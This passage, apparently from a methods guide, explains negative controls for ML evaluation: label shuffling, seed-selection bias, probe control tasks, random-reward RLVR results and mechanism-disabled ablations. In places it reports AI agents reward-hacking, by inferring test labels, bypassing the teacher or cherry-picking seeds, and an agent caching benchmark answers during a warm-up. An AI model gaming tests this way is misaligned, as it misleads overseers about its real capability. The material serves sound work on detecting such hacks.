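That researcher should look at the level of the shuffled scores as well as the p-value. A level of 97% where guessing gives 50% shows that the procedure is faulty. The p-value remains valid because the fault affects every run. If the real labels had scored 100% and none of 99 shuffles had scored above 98%, that would be good evidence of a real connection between features and labels, but the 100% would still be a worthless estimate of accuracy on new patients.

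Some steps, such as keeping the 1,000 features that vary most between samples, do not use the labels. These steps give the same result after every shuffle, so the researcher does not need to repeat them. For the same reason, the control is a poor check on any bias they introduce.

### Picking the best of many runs

Selecting the best result after training can also inflate a score. Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting values, and a number called the seed fixes them. Suppose a team trains the same model with 100 seeds and reports the one with the best test score. If the scores vary independently in a bell curve around the same true accuracy, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above that accuracy.

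In the invented case, with 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, one standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The best of 100 runs would score nearly 64% without any improvement. This inflation depends on the spread between seeds, which may be smaller than 1.5 points because models tested on the same questions tend to make some of the same mistakes. The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 1.5 standard errors for the best of 10 to 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

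A control that trains one model per shuffle would miss the effect of keeping the best of 100 models. A score 2.5 standard errors above the average beats more than 99% of single runs, so the team would probably get a low p-value from noise. The team therefore has to train 100 models on each shuffle and keep the best one, which means training 9,900 models for 99 shuffles.

For a large model this takes too much compute. A less demanding solution is to pick the seed by its validation score and use the test set only once, for the chosen seed. The test score is then free of selection bias, and the control can follow the same routine with far fewer shuffles, though using fewer raises the smallest possible p-value.

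### What the control catches and misses

So far the shuffle has covered all the labels, including those of the held-out examples. Evaluators can also shuffle only the training labels and mark the held-out answers against the true labels. The choice affects which faults they will find. The table shows what would happen to the score of a system with each fault.

| Fault | Only training labels shuffled | All labels shuffled |
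|---|---|---|
| The system has memorised the true test answers | Stays high | Falls to chance |
| The system reads the answer file that the scorer uses | Stays high | Stays high |
| The scorer accepts any answer in the right format | Stays high | Stays high |
| The method never uses the training labels | Stays high | Falls to chance |
| The choice of features uses the test labels, and the control repeats it | Stays high | Stays high |
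| Pictures from the same sample are in both sets | Falls to chance | Stays high only if whole samples are shuffled |
| An input feature gives away the answer | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |

A score that stays high after the labels are shuffled reveals a fault. For a suspected reward hack, it is usually better to shuffle only the training labels. A system that has memorised the true test answers will score poorly against shuffled test labels, so shuffling those would hide the memorisation. If the system is instead trained on shuffled labels and tested against the true answers, it will score suspiciously well.

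Shuffled-label controls don't catch leaked input features. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from hospital records, and one column shows whether the patient later received antibiotics. The model scores 95% by using that column. When the evaluators shuffle the labels, each patient keeps their own antibiotic record but gets another patient's diagnosis. The column no longer predicts the label, so the score falls to chance and the model passes the control. The model would still be useless for diagnosis, because doctors prescribe the antibiotics after they diagnose the patient.

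The permutation test correctly detects that the inputs and labels are related, but it cannot show whether that relation would be available in real use. If evaluators shuffle labels separately among patients who received antibiotics and those who did not, the shuffled scores will stay near 95%, but they would only know to do this if they already suspected the antibiotics column.

The whole-sample shuffle is a good check for models that recognise individual samples. But if all the resistant samples had gone through one microscope and all the susceptible ones through another, shuffling the samples would also break the link between microscope and label, and a model that recognised the microscope would pass. Wadduwage and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that a significant result indicates "a true, generalizable relationship" between the inputs and the labels.

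### Applying the control to weak-to-strong research

Anthropic's weak-to-strong study reports no shuffled-label control, but its descriptions of the agents' hacks suggest what one would have shown. This control would involve shuffling the teacher's labels among the training examples, rerunning each method unchanged, and scoring it against the true test labels.

A method that learns from the teacher should fall to chance when the labels are shuffled. On a task with two possible answers, chance is 50% accuracy, which is usually below the teacher's accuracy and so gives a negative PGR. With the teacher at 60% and a possible 80% for the strong model, as in the earlier example, the PGR would be −0.5. Even a PGR of 0 on a shuffled run would be a warning sign, because the method would have matched the teacher's accuracy without using the teacher's real labels.

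The hacks that bypassed the teacher, such as choosing the most common answer or running the programs, should have kept their high scores. So would a method that contained test labels inferred from earlier scores. The best-of-many-seeds hack would have had a smaller effect on the control's score, and only if the control included the selection of the best seed. With 1,000 test questions, the best of 100 seeds would gain up to about four percentage points by luck, which would move the PGR from −0.5 to −0.3.

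A high score on shuffled labels would show that the teacher's labels did not produce the gain, but it would not prove that an agent had cheated. The strong model may already be able to do the task, and a method could legitimately draw out that ability with little help from the teacher.

The average of the shuffled scores could also mislead. A method could use the strong model's knowledge to sort the examples into two groups with 80% accuracy, and use the teacher's labels only to decide which group is "correct". With shuffled labels that choice is random, so the method would score 80% in about half of the runs and 20% in the others. Its average would be 50%, the same as for a legitimate method that learned nothing. Several shuffled runs are therefore needed, because only the individual scores would show the difference.

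### Shuffling an agent's recorded results

Some AI agents record the actions they have tried and how well each one worked. The recorded scores serve as labels, so an agent that learns from experience should respond when they change. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by swapping the scores between actions.

Suppose the record gives action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.1, and the agent chooses A. It may have compared the scores, or it may have chosen whichever action is named "A" or listed first. After the researchers swap the two scores, an agent that compares scores will choose B, while one that relies on name or position will still choose A. The researchers also move each action, along with its score, to a different place in the record. This should not affect an agent that compares scores, but it may change the choice of one that picks the first entry.

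In tests with commercial language models, including GPT-6 Astra, swapping the scores changed the models' decisions but moving intact pairs did not, so the models were using the scores. Because such models can give different answers to the same question, the researchers asked each question twice with the record unchanged and subtracted the resulting disagreement.

Ordinary tests of memory can miss these differences. Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of small memory system to make the same choices with the original records and with no record. Moving intact pairs changed none of one kind's decisions but between 54% and 80% of the other's.

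### Control tasks and claims about a model's internals

Researchers also use shuffled labels to check claims about what a model represents internally. To test such claims, they often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the model's internal activity. A probe may succeed because the model represents the property or because the probe has learned the task on its own.

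An ordinary shuffle does not separate these explanations. It gives every occurrence of every word a random label, so a probe can learn nothing that helps with new sentences, and even a powerful one will score at chance. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a better control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random label and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task by memorising each word's label, although the labels have no linguistic meaning. This is the same idea as shuffling the labels of whole bacterial samples, with words in place of samples.

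Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, had low selectivity. Simple linear probes were nearly as accurate as more complex ones on the real task but much worse at memorising random labels, so their accuracy on the real task was better evidence about ELMo.

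He and colleagues combine an ordinary label shuffle with other controls. Their probes try to detect properties such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 56% (chance is 50%). One of the smaller sets has 320 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 points, so an occasional score near 56% would be unsurprising. This result makes a fault in the scoring unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the model learned the property in training. To test that, the researchers also probed the untrained model and the words of the prompt without the model.

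A shuffled label can be a stricter control than a random direction. Eftekharizadeh (2026) found this in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how language models explain their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the cue still had a causal effect inside the model while it wrote the explanation.

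In one experiment, researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the cue, then altered the activity along that direction and measured how the model's next-word prediction changed. In the model with the largest effect, the direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Altering activity along this direction had more effect than altering it along a random direction with similar geometric properties, and this held for all three seeds.

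Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled. The resulting direction could not represent the cue, but altering it by a similar amount produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with which option the cue named. The random-direction control had not revealed this because the random direction had not been fitted, and fitting may favour directions that affect the output whatever the labels are.

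Eftekharizadeh concludes that the causal claim is "not established", so the cue could still act through some other part of the model. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label control on one measure, but either of two confounds could explain the difference. The real and scrambled directions changed the model's activity by different amounts, and the cue's identity changed together with whether the cue agreed with the model's answer.

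## When random rewards still raise the score

A control run with meaningless labels should not change the score. In 2025, however, researchers found that one popular language model gained nearly as much from rewards assigned by coin flip as from rewards for correct answers. Several groups have since tried to explain this, and their experiments are also useful to a team whose own control run changes the score.

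### Rewards from a coin flip

In RLVR, the automatic checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and the answer with reward *rᵢ* gets the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

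Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose the model writes four answers and the first two are right. A working checker gives the rewards (1, 1, 0, 0). Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1, 1, −1, −1), and training favours the two right answers.

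Now suppose coin flips set the rewards, and they come out as (1, 0, 1, 0). The advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1), so training favours one right answer and one wrong one, and discourages one of each. Over many flips, the average advantage is zero for both right and wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi give a formula that covers this case. If a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

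*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A coin-flip reward accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so *J* is 0, and theory predicts that the model will drift without learning. Training on coin flips looks like an ideal negative control because it keeps the questions, the algorithm and the number of training steps the same and removes only the information about which answers are right.

### The spurious-rewards study

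In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that many RLVR researchers use. They trained it on a large set of maths questions, with 16 answers per question, and tested it on MATH-500. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%. The table shows how much it gained from each kind of reward.

| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain (percentage points) |
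|---|---|---|
| True | Right answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that match a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Answers with something in the required box | 13.8 |

With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points, so sampling noise in the test cannot explain a 21.4-point gain.

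Shao and colleagues point out that when a good model's answers are mostly right, coin flips penalise mostly right answers as well as rewarding them, so rewarding right answers does not explain the gain. They also varied the probability of a reward, and values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At a probability of zero, the score stayed flat, as expected, because every advantage is zero and the model cannot change. The gain therefore depends on updating the model, even though the updates carry no information about the answers.

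Unlike Qwen models, Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little from random rewards or got worse, although the OLMo models gained clearly from true ones. A team that tests a new kind of reward only on Qwen models could therefore credit it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that trains on the model's own majority answers and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to help the others.

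The researchers also found that the model solved problems differently after training. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it couldn't run code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. After training on random rewards, the share with code reached 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

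Some of their experiments changed the habit directly. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, it no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Incorrect rewards with the same restriction helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code cannot be the only useful habit. Another may be avoiding repetition, since rewarding the model for not repeating itself also raised its score.

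This explains what the model did better, but not how coin flips could favour one habit over another.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards raise the score because of clipping, a safety feature of GRPO. The algorithm makes several updates with each batch of answers. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch, clipping cancels further pushes in the same direction but not pushes back.

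This limit affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, but a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Random rewards can therefore keep raising the probability of common tokens, while the limit soon stops the increase for rare ones. On this account, training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. That helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose most common approach works well. It would not help an OLMo model that wrote code in 98% of its answers and was right less often with code than without.

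To test the idea, the researchers turned clipping off in three ways. The rise in code disappeared, and the score no longer improved on average. But two of the three ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which alone could have prevented a gain. The third deleted the clipping limit, and its runs were erratic, and some reached high scores.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings and drew the opposite conclusion. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and runs often improved without it and sometimes got worse with it. The team also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

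That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the large part points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out, while a small part that always points the same way can add up over hundreds of steps. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, and they suggest that clipping is not necessary for a gain, though it may make one more likely. The dispute is not settled, as Shao and colleagues still offer clipping as the explanation in a revised version from February 2026.

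### Contamination

Another possibility is that Qwen models saw the test during their original training, and that any further training on maths helps them recall the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen models, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

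This is strong evidence that the test leaked, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the gain from random rewards. The researchers therefore also trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with true rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

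Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not the model's mathematical ability, explains the gain. But long chains of arithmetic differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. The model's accuracy falls as the chains get longer, and its habits may be of little use on them. Either difference could explain why random rewards failed on the arithmetic.

The AIME competition, which has 30 questions in each test, allows a closer comparison. On the 2024 questions, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, against 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, all the substitutes for true rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Because the two tests are alike in style, the smaller gains on the 2025 questions fit contamination well. However, 30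 questions is a small sample, and the researchers suggest that the newer questions may be less like what the model had learned.

Contamination also does not explain how random rewards raise the score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5's internal activity, starts from the hypothesis that the model switches from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers, and notes that earlier work had not explained what triggers the switch.

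### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the training questions. They tested a version of Llama trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, but training broke down at around step 150. The score also rose with clipping. A smaller Qwen maths model, whose training data may also have included the test, did not gain as much.

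These results show that the effect is not confined to Qwen. They are weaker evidence against contamination because, as the researchers acknowledge, the improved Llama's base model and its teacher both show signs of exposure to MATH-500.

Their mathematical argument concerns the "damage" that random rewards do. If *n* of *G* answers are right, a perfect checker would give the right answers a combined reward of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, with each reward measured from the group's mean. When coin flips set the rewards instead, the right answers lose that whole amount on average. With 16 answers, the average loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. A model that usually gets the answer right therefore loses less on average, and its scores should fluctuate less.

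But on average, coin-flip rewards remove the entire advantage that a perfect checker would have given the right answers, however strong the model is. The formula therefore helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

The evidence from training is also mixed. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME tests, its score fluctuated but improved little, while two stronger models made early gains, which fits their account. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models already trained with reinforcement learning hardly improved, even with true rewards. Strength seems to help only if the model has an ability it is not yet using.

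### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards, otherwise a negative control, to measure such unused ability. They reason that a reward drawn independently of the answers carries no information about which ones are right, so any rise in the score must come from what the model already contains and from the prompts it sees.

Saved copies of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training were trained further with either true or random rewards, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. The earliest copy gained about half a point with either kind of reward. A copy from the end of the main training phase scored 2.5%, which true rewards raised by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. OLMo-2 then went through another phase of its original training, with more carefully selected data. A copy from shortly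 after that phase began scored 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points.

A program had generated the problems, so leaked test questions cannot explain this gain. Only four of the eight runs produced it, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from the later phase, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, so an evaluator who ran the control once could have seen a large gain or a loss.

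Another experiment tests the model-strength account directly. The researchers trained the copy from the end of the main phase and one from early in the next phase on the same written answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by luck was the same for both copies, so it cannot explain the difference.

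The prompt also affects the result. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%. The best of 32 runs overstates the typical effect, but both conditions had the same number of runs. A model can apparently improve at maths by training on prompts that contain no maths problem, as long as they include an instruction to solve one.

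The researchers concede that the model may only have learned to produce right answers more reliably, without gaining new knowledge. For an evaluator, this is still a real improvement in the score, and the labels did not contribute to it.

### The baseline

Part of the 21.4 points may come from a starting score that was too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement-learning papers with other measurements of the same untrained models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the starting score was 49%, but other researchers had reported about 64%.

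A commenter objected that a better way of testing might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain intact. The writers agreed that somebody should retest both models the same way, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained model, and their results support the worry. The official prompt gave 49.4%, and three others gave between 55.8% and 63.2%. The highest score, 68.8%, came from a prompt that put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", meaningless placeholder text, before each question. The model trained on random rewards scored about 70.8% with the official prompt, about two points above the best untrained score.

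That comparison is too harsh, because it uses the best of five prompts for the untrained model, chosen by test score, but gives the trained model no such choice. Still, it shows that much of the gain was available without training. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the official chat format, a set of markers around each question, greatly lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain comes from the model getting used to that format.

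Oertell, Zhan and colleagues argue that the choice of algorithm can also matter. Chen and colleagues summarise their experiments as showing that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### Random labels in prompts

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues reported a similarly puzzling result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. A language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". When the researchers replaced the labels in such examples with random ones, accuracy hardly dropped. The examples still showed the model what the inputs looked like, which labels were possible and how to format an answer. Min also co-authored the spurious-rewards study.

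Later work narrowed the finding. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues showed that correct labels matter a good deal on some tasks and little on others. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues systematically swapped the labels and found that large models tended to follow the swapped labels, while small ones largely ignored them. Performance barely changed with random labels partly because of the models Min's group tested.

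Random rewards in a prompt can also raise the score. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method in which Qwen2.5-7B revises its answers after reading messages about whether they earned a reward. Random messages worked less well than the method's usual ones but still beat the plain model. *TR-ICRL* suggests that because the model is usually wrong on hard questions, even a random message saying it has failed can prompt a useful second attempt. The method doesn't update the model, so clipping can't explain the gain.

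### Finding the cause

Suppose the team in the invented case, whose score rose from 60% to 70%, trains a control model on random rewards and gets 68%. The control model has not hacked the reward, because random rewards don't depend on its answers. Its eight-point gain could come from a poorly chosen baseline, from leaked test questions, or from training that helps whether or not the labels are right. Two further tests help to separate these explanations without training another model.

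The easier check is to retest the original model with several reasonable prompts, answer formats and sampling settings. The team should choose among these on validation data, and do the same for the trained models. The other check is to test all the models on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, written after the original model's training cutoff.

| Cause of the eight points | Gain with a fair baseline | Gain on fresh questions |
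|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen baseline | Disappears | Stays, if the baseline is still poor |
| Leaked test questions | Stays, unless a better prompt also brings out the memorised answers | Disappears |
| Training that helps without correct labels | Stays, unless a prompt can produce the same behaviour | Stays |

The model trained on true rewards should also take the fresh test, as a positive control. If its score doesn't rise either, the new questions may be too hard or too different to show any benefit. Wu's arithmetic test passed this check because true rewards raised the score.

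If the gain survives both tests, the team can look for the habit behind it, as Shao and colleagues did with Python. It can prompt the untrained model to use the habit, then repeat the training with a penalty for it. Repeating the control on an unrelated model shows whether the gain depends on the model already having that habit. Each of these experiments needs several seeds because the OLMo results varied so much.

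A gain can have more than one cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably had a low baseline, had been trained on test questions, and had a useful behavior that further training could strengthen. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to its 21.4-point gain.

Whatever the cause, the team should compare its method with the control instead of the untrained model. The ten-point gain it claimed then shrinks to two points, which is within the noise on 1,000 questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points on MATH-500. This gap only roughly measures what correct labels contribute, because the two kinds of training changed the model differently. The model relied more and more on code when trained with random rewards, whereas with true rewards its use of code rose at first and then fell as it became better at solving problems in words.

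## Switching off the proposed mechanism

In a mechanism-disabled control, the team switches off the component that supposedly causes the gain, keeps everything else the same and predicts beforehand that the gain will disappear.

Suppose the new method in the invented case gives the model a memory of solved problems. Before answering a question, the model looks up the most similar problem and reads its solution. The team claims that reading these solutions raises the score from 60% to 70%. For the control, the team could keep the memory but make the lookup return the solution to a randomly chosen problem. If the claim is right, the score should fall back to about 60%.

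### Controls and ablations

An ablation also removes a component, but its purpose is to measure how much the component contributes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the usual design, in which researchers remove one component at a time from the full system, rerun the test and attribute the drop in score to that component. A drop of any size is informative. A negative control can refute a specific claim, because the team has committed in advance to a prediction of no effect.

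If the team simply deletes the memory, the prompts get shorter, the model does less computation per question, and some of the code never runs. Any of these changes could lower the score. The control should therefore use the same amount of computation, number of parameters and code path as the full system, as well as receive the same tuning effort.

*Oscillatory Processing Units as a computing substrate for biomimetic intelligence* (2026) switches off the proposed mechanism in a circuit that steers a virtual robot away from collisions. It redirects connections to inactive destinations instead of deleting them, so the circuit keeps the same number of connections but the redirected ones have no effect.

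A control that supplies wrong information can exaggerate the value of the right information. *Beyond Correctness* separates the two effects. If *Q* is the score, then

*Q*(right) − *Q*(wrong) = [*Q*(right) − *Q*(none)] + [*Q*(none) − *Q*(wrong)].

The first bracket is the value of having the information, and the second is the harm done by wrong information. The researchers applied this to TabLLM, a language model that makes predictions from tables. They measured how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a credit dataset, permuting the column names lowered the score by 0.066, but replacing them with meaningless labels raised it by 0.003, so the real names had not helped. On a bank dataset, the real names scored 0.089 higher than meaningless ones, but permuted names scored 0.032 higher than the real ones. Across nine datasets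 the two comparisons roughly agreed, with average differences from the real names of 0.112 for permuted names and 0.088 for meaningless ones.

The team with the memory has the same problem, since a randomly chosen solution may mislead the model. The team could add a second control in which the lookup returns neutral text of the same length.

### Ways of disabling a component

The table shows four ways of disabling the memory.

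| Method | In the example | What stays in place | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | No lookup | The rest of the system | Prompt length and computation change too |
| Replace it with noise | The lookup returns random text | Prompt length and computation | Strange input may do harm of its own |
| Shuffle its input | The lookup returns another problem's solution | Length, style and vocabulary | Wrong solutions may mislead, or still teach a useful style |
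| Leave it untrained | A lookup model with random weights picks the problem | Architecture and parameter count | An untrained model may still find some similar problems |

The last method has a well-known precedent in work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a model to its classification. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the model has learned should change when its learned weights are replaced. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed, and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. They had looked convincing because edges often coincide with the object in the picture.

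Researchers who study the inside of language models have several ways to disable a single neuron. They may set its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on a different prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these methods remove different amounts of signal. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, and measured a neuron's activity on each. For the true statement, let *m* be the midpoint of the two values and Δ the false value minus the true one. Setting the neuron to *v* then gives it the dose

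λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the signal about truth, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have had for the false statement. Suppose its activity is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, so *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −2 rather than 0, which signals "false" twice as strongly as the false statement does. Setting it to an average of 5 gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place.

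Each method leaves something different in place, so some researchers use several. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) used language models' internal activity to predict people's brain activity as they followed stories. The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, features shifted in time, swapped layer labels and shuffled words. No single kind was always the hardest to beat. Random features that fluctuated realistically over time were strongest in 1,108 comparisons, and time-shifted features were strongest in 1,097.

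Jia compared each result with its strongest control, and on average the real features did worse in all three datasets. This comparison is too strict, because the best of several noisy controls benefits from luck. These results therefore don't show that the real features were useless, but they don't support a general advantage either.

### Checking the switch

The team has to check that the mechanism was active in the real run and inactive in the control. If a bug makes the lookup return empty text in both runs, the two scores will match, and the team will wrongly conclude that solved problems do not help.

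*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in a system of AI agents that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one project, the system compared eight versions of cross-validation, and all eight returned identical results, with a bias of exactly zero. Its check for invented numbers found nothing wrong, because the program had produced the zeros. The system also looks for identical ablations in its code before running it, but different pieces of code can still behave identically. When a person told the system to check whether the versions gave different outcomes, a new run produced real differences.

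Failures in the control can be hard to spot. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents search for better ways to train a model and share a history of what they have tried. The researchers wanted a control without this history. The agents read it from shared files as well as from their prompts, so removing it from the prompts alone would not have been enough. In a normal run, 57.9% of the agents' commands whose arguments the researchers could parse targeted these files. The researchers therefore closed three channels through which the agents received the history. The agents still had to edit the best program so far, which reflects earlier successes, so the control tests only the value of the written records.

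Both checks are easier if the team records what the mechanism did. For the memory, the team could log every solution the lookup returned and count how many matched the question in each run.

### The score to expect from a disabled mechanism

Disabling a mechanism does not always return the score to the original baseline. A study of reading times shows that a useless component can lower the score.

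People take longer to read words that are hard to predict. A language model forms its prediction over many layers, and Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested whether words that the model settles late also take people longer to read. They calculated the surprisal *sᵢ* of each word, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, after each layer *i* of *L*. The word's resolution depth is

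*D* = Σ *vᵢ*|*sᵢ* − *sᵢ₋₁*| / Σ |*sᵢ* − *sᵢ₋₁*|, where *vᵢ* = (*i* − ½)/*L*.

This is the average position of the changes in surprisal, weighted by their size. It is near 0 if the prediction changes only in the early layers and near 1 if it changes only in the late ones.

Across eight collections of reading times and ten models, adding *D* improved held-out predictions by 0.26 millinats per word (a millinat is a thousandth of a unit of log-likelihood), a small but statistically clear gain (p = 0.001). The researchers then shuffled every layer except the last and recalculated *D*. The gain fell to −0.016 millinats per word, which is effectively zero.

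In some of the smaller collections, both the real and the shuffled *D* made predictions worse. Each version adds two coefficients to the statistical model, and uninformative coefficients fit noise. When Riccio and Maturo treated the collections as a sample, the average gain from the real *D* was only 0.07 over the model without *D* (p = 0.37), but 0.23 over the model with the shuffled *D* (p = 0.016). The comparison with the shuffled *D* is the better test of whether layer order carries information, because both models have the same number of coefficients. The comparison with the model without *D* is a better guide to whether to expect *D* to improve predictions on a new collection.

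The researchers also tested untrained networks, which had a gain of −0.03, compared with 0.22 for trained ones. This control is weaker than those figures suggest. The usual method for reading predictions from the middle layers requires training, so the researchers used a cruder one for both kinds of network. With that method, nearly all of the trained networks' gain came from the first layer. The gain fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out the initial readout, leaving little to compare with the untrained networks.

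A disabled mechanism can also score above the baseline. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) tests whether a set of descriptors adds anything to conventional measurements of a neural network. The real descriptors gave a gain of 0.161. A placebo that kept only their statistical link to the conventional measurements typically gained 0.110, and one without that link gained 0.031. In the main comparison, the placebo's gain had a median of 0.129 and a 95th percentile of 0.219, so the real gain was well within the placebo's range. Comparing the real gain only with zero, or with a placebo made of pure noise, would have made the descriptors look successful.

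### When the gain vanishes

*When to Ponder* (Sim, 2025) studies test-time training, in which a model keeps updating a small part of its weights as it reads. Sim's method decides whether each chunk of computer code is worth an update. On normal code, it reduced the smallest model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14.9%, from 2.324 to 1.977. When Sim shuffled the tokens in the same code, the reduction was only 0.8%.

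Sim concluded that the method learns from the order of the code and does not exploit leaked information, since a leak would probably help on shuffled text too. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the control does not rule out a leak. Without any updates, shuffling raised the loss from 2.324 to 6.382, so the model could barely predict the shuffled text. The part that updates had been trained on ordinary code, and it might be able to exploit a leak there but not in shuffled code. The result also comes from a single run.

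Even a control that gives the predicted result cannot show that the mechanism is legitimate, because the mechanism may itself be the hack. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes a speed test that used the same inputs for a warm-up and for the timed run. An agent stored the answers during the warm-up, so the timed run measured only how long it took to look them up. If the agent had credited its speed to this cache, disabling the cache would have supported the claim, because the program would have slowed down as predicted.

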